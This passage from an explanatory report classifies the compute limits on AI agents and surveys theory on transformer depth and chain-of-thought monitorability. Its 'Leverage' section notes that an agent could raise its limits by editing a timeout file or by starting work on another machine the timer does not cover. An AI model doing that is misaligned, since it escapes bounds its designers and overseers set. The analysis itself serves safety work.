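# Compute limits built into an AI model and compute caps enforced from outside it

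## Where a limit on an agent's computation can sit

A compute limit is a bound on how much calculation a computer system can do before it has to answer, stop or wait for permission to continue. AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop to carry out tasks, work under many such limits at once. Some are built into the model. For example, a network with 61 layers applies all 61 and then produces an output, whatever the task. Others are enforced from outside, such as by a timer that ends a program after ten minutes or a billing system that refuses a request because the account is empty. The two kinds differ in what stops the work and in who or what could change the limit, though they can look much the same to a user, since the work stops either way.

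### From a token to an agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Each token of the text so far enters as a list of numbers, and the lists go through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Du, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does a Token Cost?* that generation can end either when the model produces a special end token or when the text reaches a maximum length that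 somebody chose beforehand.

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is text they produce before the answer and read back as input. Each token requires another forward pass, so a model that writes more also computes more.

All of this yields only text. For the text to have effects, a harness has to run the model in a loop, carry out its tool calls and return the results. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states, "The model never runs anything." The model outputs a request, such as one to read a file, and the harness reads the file and returns the contents as another message. The model then outputs its next request or a final answer. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* adds memory of past interactions to the harness's functions, and the documentation of Cloudflare, a network services company, adds control over whether the agent continues or stops.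 That control makes the harness an obvious place to put a limit.

A tool call made through the harness may start a program on another machine, such as a laptop, a rented server or a cluster. That program does its own computation under the operating system's rules, and the account holder pays for it. A model might write a short script in fifty tokens that then runs for an hour. An agent's computation therefore happens in at least two places, where the model runs and where the programs it starts run, and a limit on one does not necessarily affect the other.

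### The work behind one token

*Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) lists the matrix multiplications that a standard layer performs in a forward pass. If each token is represented by a list of *h* numbers, the layer needs 3*h*² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to prepare the token for attention, *h*² to combine what attention returns, and 8*h*² for the feed-forward block, for a total of 12*h*². Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is the source of the usual rule of two operations per parameter, so the layer performs 24*h*² operations for each token.

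Attention costs something on top, because the new token has to be compared with the earlier ones. With *i* tokens of text so far and *l* layers, the total for the next token is

24*h*²*l* + 4*ihl* = 24*h*²*l* (1 + *i*/6*h*).

Only the attention term grows with the length of the text. If *h* is 4,096, attention doubles the computation per token once the text reaches about 24,600 tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a sum of the same form, twice the parameter count plus an attention term, which it takes from a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. Neither expression includes the difficulty of the token, because a standard transformer sends every token through every layer once and cannot stop early on an easy token or repeat layers for a hard one.

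Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, a gating function sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a forward pass uses only a fraction of the parameters. The number of operations per token is then about twice the number of active parameters, before attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts and runs six of them, plus one that all tokens share. That comes to about 98 billion operations per token, or 98 trillion for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The text affects which six routed experts run in each layer but not how many, so the model performs as many of these operations for a comma as for the last digit of a long multiplication.

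The standard design does the same work for every token, which looks wasteful, and Du and colleagues measured how wasteful it is. They took correct answers written by a model with 72 billion parameters and had smaller models predict each next token, given the correct text up to that point. On three sets of mathematics and programming problems, a model with half a billion parameters reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens. But when it had to write the whole answer itself, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below the large model's. Engineers have several ways to reduce the waste, and some deployed systems depart from the standard design. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Routers send easy work to models that need less compute, and adaptive-depth designs vary the number of layers used per token.

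A network's structure bounds other quantities besides total work. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work, the number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Depth may matter more than the 98 billion operations of total work for what a model can figure out before it writes anything down.

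### Three kinds of limit

An architectural limit, such as the number of layers, follows from the network's structure and holds whatever the surrounding software does. A configured limit also acts inside the model's computation, but whoever runs the model sets it. For example, some experimental designs pass a token through the same block of layers repeatedly, and the operator chooses how many times. An environmental cap comes from something outside the model that counts use and stops or refuses work once the cap is reached. The part that counts is called a meter, and it may track tokens, seconds, processor time or money.

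To place an unfamiliar limit, it helps to ask:

1. What enforces it?
2. Where does its value sit?
3. Can any action open to the agent during a run reach that place?

The answers for some familiar limits, in an ordinary deployment, are as follows.

| Limit | What enforces it | Where the value sits | Can the agent reach it during a run? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer count | The network's structure | The model's weights and definition | No | Architectural |
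| Context window | Position encoding, training, the server | Weights, configuration file, server settings | Only with access to the server's settings | Mixed |
| Maximum output length | The software that generates tokens | Each request the harness sends | Only if it can alter those requests | Configured |
| Reasoning effort | The model's trained response to the setting | Each request the harness sends | Only if it can alter those requests | Configured, loosely |
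| Wall-clock timeout | A timer in the harness or tool | Harness settings, or the tool call itself | Yes, if the tool call carries the timeout | Environmental |
| Processor quota | The operating system | System settings on the machine | Only with administrator rights | Environmental |
| Spending limit | The provider's billing system | The account | Only with rights over the account | Environmental |

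Most of the "only if" entries depend on how somebody set up the machine. An agent with a file-editing tool may well be able to reach its harness's settings if they are kept in an ordinary file on the same computer, but not if that file is on a different computer. The third question therefore has to be answered separately for each deployment rather than once for each type of limit.

Reasoning effort differs from the other entries because it sets no strict limit. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for developers who use the company's Claude models, offers five levels and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still thinks about hard problems, but less. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting also changes how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes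 before it returns to the user. DeepSeek-V4's highest mode works partly through training with different penalties on length, and partly through an instruction at the start of the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's own. None of these mechanisms meters computation, so developers who want a firm limit also have to set the maximum output length, which Anthropic describes as a hard limit on thinking and reply together.

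The maximum output length fits better with the configured limits than with the environmental caps, because it acts only on the model's own token-by-token computation. One could still call it an environmental cap, since software outside the network counts the tokens and ends the generation. The limit covers a single request. Anthropic's newer models can produce up to 128,000 tokens per request, so a harness that sends fifty requests in a run gets that allowance fifty times. Limiting the whole run requires a running total across requests, and a meter that keeps this total is an environmental cap even though it counts tokens. The usage limit on Anthropic's chat service works this way for each account, with reading the prompt, processing files, thinking and replying all drawing on one allowance.

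*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can predict the resources they will use, classifies budgets by what the agent uses up. Internal budgets chiefly cover the tokens a model generates, while external ones cover resources such as the money, time and inventory that its actions commit. The paper's cap of 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle is therefore internal, even though a run that exceeds it is truncated from outside and scored as a failure. Classified by enforcement, the cap belongs with timeouts and spending limits. The paper's division suits a study of forecasting, but a study of what an agent can get around has to classify limits by what enforces them.

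### The context window as a mixed case

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can draw on when it produces a response, including the response itself. People often describe it as a property of the model, like its size, and in early transformers it was. Attention alone does not account for word order, so designers added a learned table with one entry for each position. *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (2023) notes that training therefore fixes a maximum input length. A table with 512 rows has no row for token 513, and changing a server setting cannot add one.

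Most later models use rotary position embedding, which rotates a token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. An angle exists for every position, so the limit on text length becomes a soft one. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) explains that text longer than any in training produces larger rotations, which take attention outside the range of values it was trained on. Engineers can counter this by rescaling the rotations to fit longer text into that range, or by training on longer text. DeepSeek-AI began training DeepSeek-V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens and increased the length in stages to a million.

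For example, the model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, published by Alibaba's model developer Qwen, gives the model a native context window of 262,144 tokens. An operator can raise that to 1,010,000 by editing a few lines of a configuration file or adding options to the command that starts the server. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a guide to running the model on a popular serving program, offers the change as a feature to switch on. The rescaling may make the model somewhat worse on short texts. Qwen advises operators who run out of memory to shrink the window, but to keep it at 128,000 tokens or more if possible, because the model uses the space for reasoning.

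With hosted models, the limit a customer meets may be set even further from the network. Developers once had to add a special header to requests of more than 200,000 tokens to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic dropped that requirement in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, and the same requests then went through without the header, so the barrier at 200,000 tokens had been a rule on the server.

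So the three questions can have several answers for one limit. Position encoding and training determine how long a text the network can use well, a configuration file sets the longest text the operator allows, and the server's memory and rules may impose a lower limit than either. Reporting "the context window" without saying which of these limits applies leaves it unclear whether an agent could change it. An agent can sometimes keep working after the window fills. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes compaction, in which the server summarizes the earlier parts of a conversation so that it can continue past the limit. The window stays the same size, but the agent has less detail about what came before.

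### Leverage

Compaction shows that asking only whether an agent can change a number is too narrow. An agent has leverage over a limit if it can take an action that changes the limit or changes how much the limit restricts the agent. For example, it might edit a timeout, or leave the timeout unchanged and start a job on a second machine where the timer does not run. The third classifying question covers only the edit, so a "no" in the table does not rule out leverage. The layer count is the clearest example, because no tool call alters it, but a model that can run programs may not need to do a long calculation in its layers.

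A task-limited system is supposed to do one job within known bounds and then stop, and its designers plan around those bounds. If an agent can raise a limit on its computation, or move its work where the limit doesn't apply, the system can do more than the designers prepared for.

When an agent gets tools and outside computers, do environmental caps such as a quota or a bill replace its architecture as the effective limit on its computation? And which limits can the agent influence, those built into the model or those imposed from outside? A transformer can already extend its serial depth beyond its layers by writing, because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out, any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the chain of thought. A well-placed quota, however, may be out of the agent's reach.

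## What mathematics proves about a single forward pass

A quota limits an agent's total work, while the layer count limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces a token. Extra hardware does not raise that number of steps. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, has some exact results about what a fixed stack of layers can compute. These results apply to a single forward pass, so they exclude whatever a model gains by writing text or calling tools.

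### Circuits and their depth

A circuit consists of simple components, called gates, and wires that carry each gate's output to other gates and never loop back. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

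If each gate works as soon as its inputs arrive, the running time depends on the circuit's depth, not its size. For example, one person with a calculator needs seven additions in a row to sum eight numbers. Four people can add four pairs at the same time, then two of them add the results in pairs, and one adds the last two sums. This still takes seven additions, but only three rounds. In general, *n* numbers take about log₂ *n* rounds, or about 20 for a million numbers.

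A single circuit accepts inputs of one length only. Theorists therefore study families that have one circuit for each input length *n*, and they ask how size and depth grow with *n*. They usually require the size to be polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of *n*. Three classes of problems matter here:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that such families solve at constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that accept any number of inputs.
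- TC⁰ also allows majority gates and keeps the depth constant.
- NC¹ allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow in proportion to log *n*.

AC⁰ lies inside TC⁰, which lies inside NC¹. NC¹ lies inside LOGSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory, and LOGSPACE lies inside PTIME, the problems it can solve in polynomial time. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute majority, so AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that any class after TC⁰ is larger than the one before it, or even that PTIME is larger than TC⁰ (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

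### Why a transformer stays inside TC⁰

Most operations in a transformer layer are arithmetic on one token's numbers, which a shallow circuit can do. Attention is harder because it takes a weighted average over all *n* tokens of the text. Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *n* rounds, so with two-input gates the circuit's depth would grow with the length of the text.

Majority gates avoid that growth. An engineer can pad a majority gate with constant 1s or 0s so that it tests whether at least *k* of its other inputs are 1. Using one such gate for every *k*, in parallel, a circuit can count the 1s in a constant number of levels. A more elaborate version of this method adds *n* numbers of about log *n* bits each. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the proof works by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joining the circuits. Each layer adds a constant amount of depth,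 and the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the whole network has constant depth.

The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. The usual assumption is about log *n* bits of precision for a text of *n* tokens, or 20 bits for a million tokens, which is enough to give each token a weight of one millionth and average over the whole text. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the transformer can compute only functions in the smaller class AC⁰. With unlimited precision it could compute much more, but no real machine has that. Deployed models use number formats with a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32, so which idealization fits them best is a matter of judgment.

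The TC⁰ limit is also fairly tight. If the list of numbers for each token can grow polynomially with the text's length *n*, transformers with log *n* bits of precision can solve every problem in TC⁰, including sorting, multiplication and division.

### Composing a long list of permutations

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of rearrangements, each specifying where every cup moves. The task is to work out where the cups end up. Finding the final values of five variables after a program swaps them many times is the same problem.

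Following the cups takes one step per rearrangement. Combining rearrangements is faster, because two in a row amount to a single one. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces a million rearrangements to half a million, and after 20 rounds one remains. Five cups have only 120 possible rearrangements, so a small circuit of two-input gates can combine two of them by looking up the result in a table of 120 × 120 entries. The depth grows with log *n*, so the problem is in NC¹.

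David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is also as hard as anything in NC¹. His proof turns logic gates into lists of rearrangements. Let A move the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The list "do A, do B, undo A, undo B" moves the cup in position 1 to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3, and it leaves every other cup out of place too. But if A and its undoing are missing, B and its undoing cancel, and all the cups return to where they began. The same happens if B and its undoing are missing. The list therefore works as an AND gate, because the cups end up displaced only if A and B are both present.

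The combined effect is again a cycle through all five positions, so it can serve as A or B in a larger AND. A NOT gate doesn't lengthen the list, because its rearrangement can merge with the last one. A logical formula with *d* levels of AND gates becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ rearrangements, which is about a million for ten levels. If *d* grows like log *n*, the list has polynomial length. A constant-depth circuit that could compose any such list could therefore evaluate every formula of logarithmic depth, which would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class.

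So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log *n* bits of precision composes every list correctly. The difficulty comes from the structure of five-cup rearrangements rather than the length of the list. With four cups the construction fails, and TC⁰ circuits can handle lists of any length. They can also handle five cups if every rearrangement is a rotation, because they only need to add the shifts and take the remainder after dividing by five.

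This limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. It is asymptotic, so it gives no length at which errors begin. Combining a million rearrangements in pairs takes 20 rounds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, which would allow three layers per round. Memorizing results would reduce the number of rounds. There are about 207 million possible blocks of four rearrangements, and a network that stored the outcome of each would need only 10 rounds. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't constrain any single deployed model, because a limited context window admits only finitely many texts and a big enough table could hold all the answers. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a network that gets one list wrong at each length fails by this standard even if it gets nearly all the others right.

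### Is the assumption still open?

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so assumptions that were open in August may since have been resolved. No proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal or different appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The most closely related new result is the proof that VP and VNP differ, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on November 23. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and the proof concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of applying logic gates. It shows that these circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum over all permutations that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the result doesn't carry over to logic circuits, because algebraic circuits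 could be much weaker, and that the proof contains no technique for separating the traditional classes. Those classes include TC⁰ and NC¹.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication produced a lower bound for ordinary logic circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a computer-checked version, which states that any circuit of two-input gates that decides whether all the entries on a list are different must have slightly more than linear size. This falls far short of separating TC⁰ from NC¹, which would require proving that some NC¹ problem needs more than polynomial size at constant depth. The list problem also can't separate the two classes, because a shallow circuit can solve it by comparing every pair of entries at once.

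There is some reason to hold the assumption less firmly than before. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that a basic problem about logical formulas takes exponential time, supported many conditional results until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson reports that he lowered his probability that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the VP result. Neither change bears directly on TC⁰. But complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ for much the same reason they believe P and NP differ, which is that nobody has found a way to make the classes coincide.

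If someone proved them equal, the cups would no longer be an example, but other examples rest on weaker assumptions. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) assumes only that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of LOGSPACE. Its task gives a model a graph made of two separate pieces and asks which of two points is connected to a starting point. The paper proves that a majority vote over polynomially many attempts, each of constant length, has an accuracy of at most one half plus an amount that vanishes as the graph grows. This is because the vote is itself a TC⁰ computation, so a vote over TC⁰ attempts is still in TC⁰. A compute budget that allows a thousand forward passes side by side therefore can't replace passes that build on one another, as in a long chain of thought.

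Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general, so TC⁰ circuits could not solve it even if TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

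### Limits that need no assumption

Some limits are proved outright, but only for weaker machines or in narrower circumstances. A transformer whose precision stays constant as the text grows can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of a string's characters are 1s, is not in AC⁰, so no such transformer can solve it for strings of every length. The same is true of encoders, in which every position can read every other, if their attention picks out a single position instead of averaging over many.

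Current language models are decoders, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions. *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves an unconditional bound for decoders without assuming constant precision. The task is a chain of look-ups, in which each result determines which entry to read in the next table. To complete *L* look-ups, a decoder with *L* layers needs a width that grows as a power of the length of the text. Width here means the number of attention heads times the length of each token's list of numbers times the bits of precision. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller width is enough.

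The proof relies on the one-way flow of information in a decoder, which computes what it stores about an early table before it reads the later text that determines which entry it will need. A narrow decoder cannot store everything it might need, and each additional layer lets it look back only once more. An encoder doesn't have this limitation. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough, because it would imply new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits where known methods have failed.

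The bound of Chen, Peng and Wu holds whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹, but it doesn't apply to a wide enough decoder, whereas the conditional limit on permutations holds at any polynomial width. Their bound is also asymptotic, and its power of *n* may be very small for a network with many layers, so it gives no usable figure for a 61-layer model. More recent unconditional results, such as those of Bavandpour and colleagues in 2025, mostly concern how long a chain of thought must be for particular problems.

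### Opaque serial depth

To compare two networks, a developer needs a number rather than a growth rate. Layer count is one such number, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer. A normalization step, which rescales a token's numbers, could be its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer arguably performs more sequential steps than a plain matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth instead, because it depends on the function the network computes and not on how engineers divide the network into layers.

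In their circuits each wire carries a number with a fixed precision. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it may apply a piecewise smooth function to one number. For a network that computes a function *f*, they define

Depth(*f*) = the smallest possible value of the longest path, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute *f*.

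Polynomial size here means polynomial in the number of parameters. The condition rules out a huge table with an answer for every possible input, even though the table's depth grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The condition makes little difference for current transformers, which typically have far more inputs than steps of depth, but it could matter for much deeper future designs.

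They then mark the points in a computation that a person could interpret, such as the input and output tokens of a standard language model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit from one interpretable point to the next. The count restarts with each token a transformer writes, so a reply of 10,000 tokens has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, even though producing it takes far more sequential steps.

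Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a given network. However, any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, and the network itself is nearly such a circuit. All that remains is to break large sums into additions of two numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

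- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit does four multiplications at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output unit does four multiplications at once and adds the products, which takes 3 steps.

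The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, each of the sums would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the bound would rise to 25. The number of multiplications would rise from 24 to more than a million, so widening a network adds little serial depth for the number of multiplications it requires.

The same procedure works for full-sized language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bounds in the table by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. Each bound is for the longest text the model supports. The last column shows the bound divided by the number of layers.

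| Model | Layers | Longest text (tokens) | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,000 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 188 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 steps at full length. Reading in the token and producing the output add 48 steps, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the text length adds only eight steps, two for each of the four layers that attend to the whole text. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

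Most of the 4,490 steps in this bound are rounds of addition, in matrix multiplications or in normalization, and a single useful inference may take up many layers. The bound therefore doesn't mean that the model can carry out 4,490 steps of reasoning without writing anything down. Because the figure is an upper bound, a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Depth limits how long a calculation can be, but the model may need only a few steps to answer a hard question if training has stored the answer in the weights.

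Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound from a network's code in a few seconds. Its figures are 27 to 29% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. The program gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about the same number of active parameters, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less serial depth. The comparison is rough because their mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers against Gemma's 48, which accounts for a good part of the difference, and because they measured it on a text of 512 tokens.

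### The Redwood Research version

The definition lets the user decide which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a point contains, or asking what training shaped that point to do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replaces this judgment with a more specific rule. A point counts as interpretable if the model learned in its initial training to produce human-understandable material there, its possible outputs have not expanded beyond that material, and developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data.

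Developers can apply the rule before training, since it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. The rule doesn't consider the text the model actually produces, so if later training makes a chain of thought garbled, the tokens still count as interpretable and the measured depth stays the same. The definition also treats any computer the model uses through tool calls as outside the system.

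Their circuits differ too. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues can afford such a loose limit because theorists doubt that a modest increase in width buys much depth in general. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is then roughly

*L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

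where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each logarithm comes from a large sum that the circuit performs in pairs. The formula assumes that the feed-forward block is four times as wide as the token's list of numbers, that each attention head works with about 128 numbers, and that every layer attends to the whole text.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, uses 1,152 numbers per token and handles texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the last two figures, rounded up, are 11 and 15, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Gemma doesn't fully meet the formula's assumptions. Adjusting for its larger attention heads and 512-token windows lowers the result to about 1,870.

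Both figures are less than half of 4,490, for the same network. The difference comes from which sums each formula counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a separate sum for every normalization step and two sums over the text in each attention layer, while Sheffield and colleagues count none for normalization and only one over the text. Both counts can be right, since a circuit can do the extra sums alongside the matrix multiplications and rescale afterwards, so neither number means much alone. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both figures calculated the same way.

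Measured like this, serial depth has changed slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that it closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models, and that no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high for its number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations as extra depth.

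By the same formula, a developer would loosen this limit mainly by running more layers. A network with 4,096 numbers per token has a depth of about 80 steps per layer when it processes a text of 32,768 tokens. Increasing the 4,096 numbers to 8,192 roughly quadruples the work in the matrix multiplications but adds only four steps per layer, or 5%. Doubling the number of layers, or running the same layers twice as some looped designs do, doubles the total depth.

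## What theory says once a model can write, remember and call tools

A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can compute in one forward pass, but agents rarely do a task in one pass. They write text and read it back, keep notes, and start programs on other machines. Theorists have proved much about what each of these adds. In most of the proofs, the model does a small piece of a long calculation in each pass and leaves the result where the next pass can read it.

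### One gate per token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a circuit with *T* gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing about *T* tokens. The model writes the gates' values one at a time. The position encoding stores the circuit's wiring by giving, at each position, the type of the next gate and the two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, the feed-forward block applies the gate, and the model outputs the result as a token.

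For example, suppose a circuit computes "*x*₂ and not *x*₁", with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. The model first writes 1, the value of "not *x*₁". In the next pass it reads that 1 and *x*₂, and writes 1, the value of the whole expression. Each pass evaluates one gate, so a circuit with a million levels needs more tokens but no more layers. The five-cup problem also becomes easy, because the model can write down where the cups stand after each rearrangement, using a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

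The extra tokens have to contain intermediate results to help. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once. They also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Models that received the same intermediate results as training labels, but did not read them back as input, did worse than models that wrote them out. The benefit therefore comes from rereading the results and not just from the extra information in training.

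Very short chains of thought add little computational power. If a model writes 20 tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, only about a million chains are possible, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would write. When the number of tokens grows like log *n*, where *n* is the input length, the number of possible chains is polynomial in *n*, so a shallow circuit of polynomial size can still compute the same result.

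*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the amount it writes, given an input of *n* tokens and numbers with about log *n* bits.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most LOGSPACE |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, and at most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to *n* |
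| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly PTIME |

The cup problem is a regular language, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help.

The last row needs a proof in each direction. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer writing *t* tokens with roughly (*n* + *t*)² comparisons, because each pass compares the new token with all the earlier ones. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can therefore solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate any computer for a given number of steps.

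### Imitating a Turing machine

Their model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a control unit with a fixed number of states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol, moves the head at most one place and changes state.

The transformer writes one token per machine step, recording only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The tape's contents can be worked out from these records, much as a chess player can work out what stands on a square from the list of moves. One part of attention adds up the head's moves so far to find its current position. Another part finds the last step at which the head was there and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote. The feed-forward block then looks up the machine's rule for the current state and that symbol, and the model writes the next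 token.

If the number of tokens is unlimited, constructions of this kind can simulate any Turing machine for as long as it runs. They are therefore Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm. The theorems show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training would find them.

### Whether one fixed model is enough

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) objects that many of these proofs change the model as the text grows. The proofs usually assume a context window that holds text of any length, or numbers whose precision increases with the length. A network with a longer window or more precise numbers is a different network, so the proofs describe a family of models, whereas a developer deploys a single model with a fixed window and precision.

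When the text outgrows the context window, software has to select which tokens the model receives. Cui and colleagues show that the selection method determines how much the system can compute. If the software replaces old text with a summary, as in compaction, the working memory stays constant however long the system runs, because everything it keeps has to fit in the window. If the software instead slides the window along the text and appends each new token to the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input.

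Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding makes the rotations that encode position repeat eventually and turns very small attention weights into zeros. More precision helps only to a limited extent, because in a network with *L* layers, changing one earlier token in a text of *n* tokens changes the output by at most a constant times (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, so on long enough expressions the model can't keep any fixed margin between the right token and the runner-up.

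This result is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's because the two proofs assume different kinds of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal allow attention to put all its weight on the one relevant token, however long the text is. Qiao and colleagues use standard attention with a ceiling on its scores, so the weight on any single token shrinks as the text grows.

Like the TC⁰ bound, the impossibility result is only asymptotic, so the thinning may not matter much at realistic lengths. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, and in a text of 128,000 tokens, a token whose score is 17 higher than all the others gets more than 99% of the weight.

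### Memory outside the network

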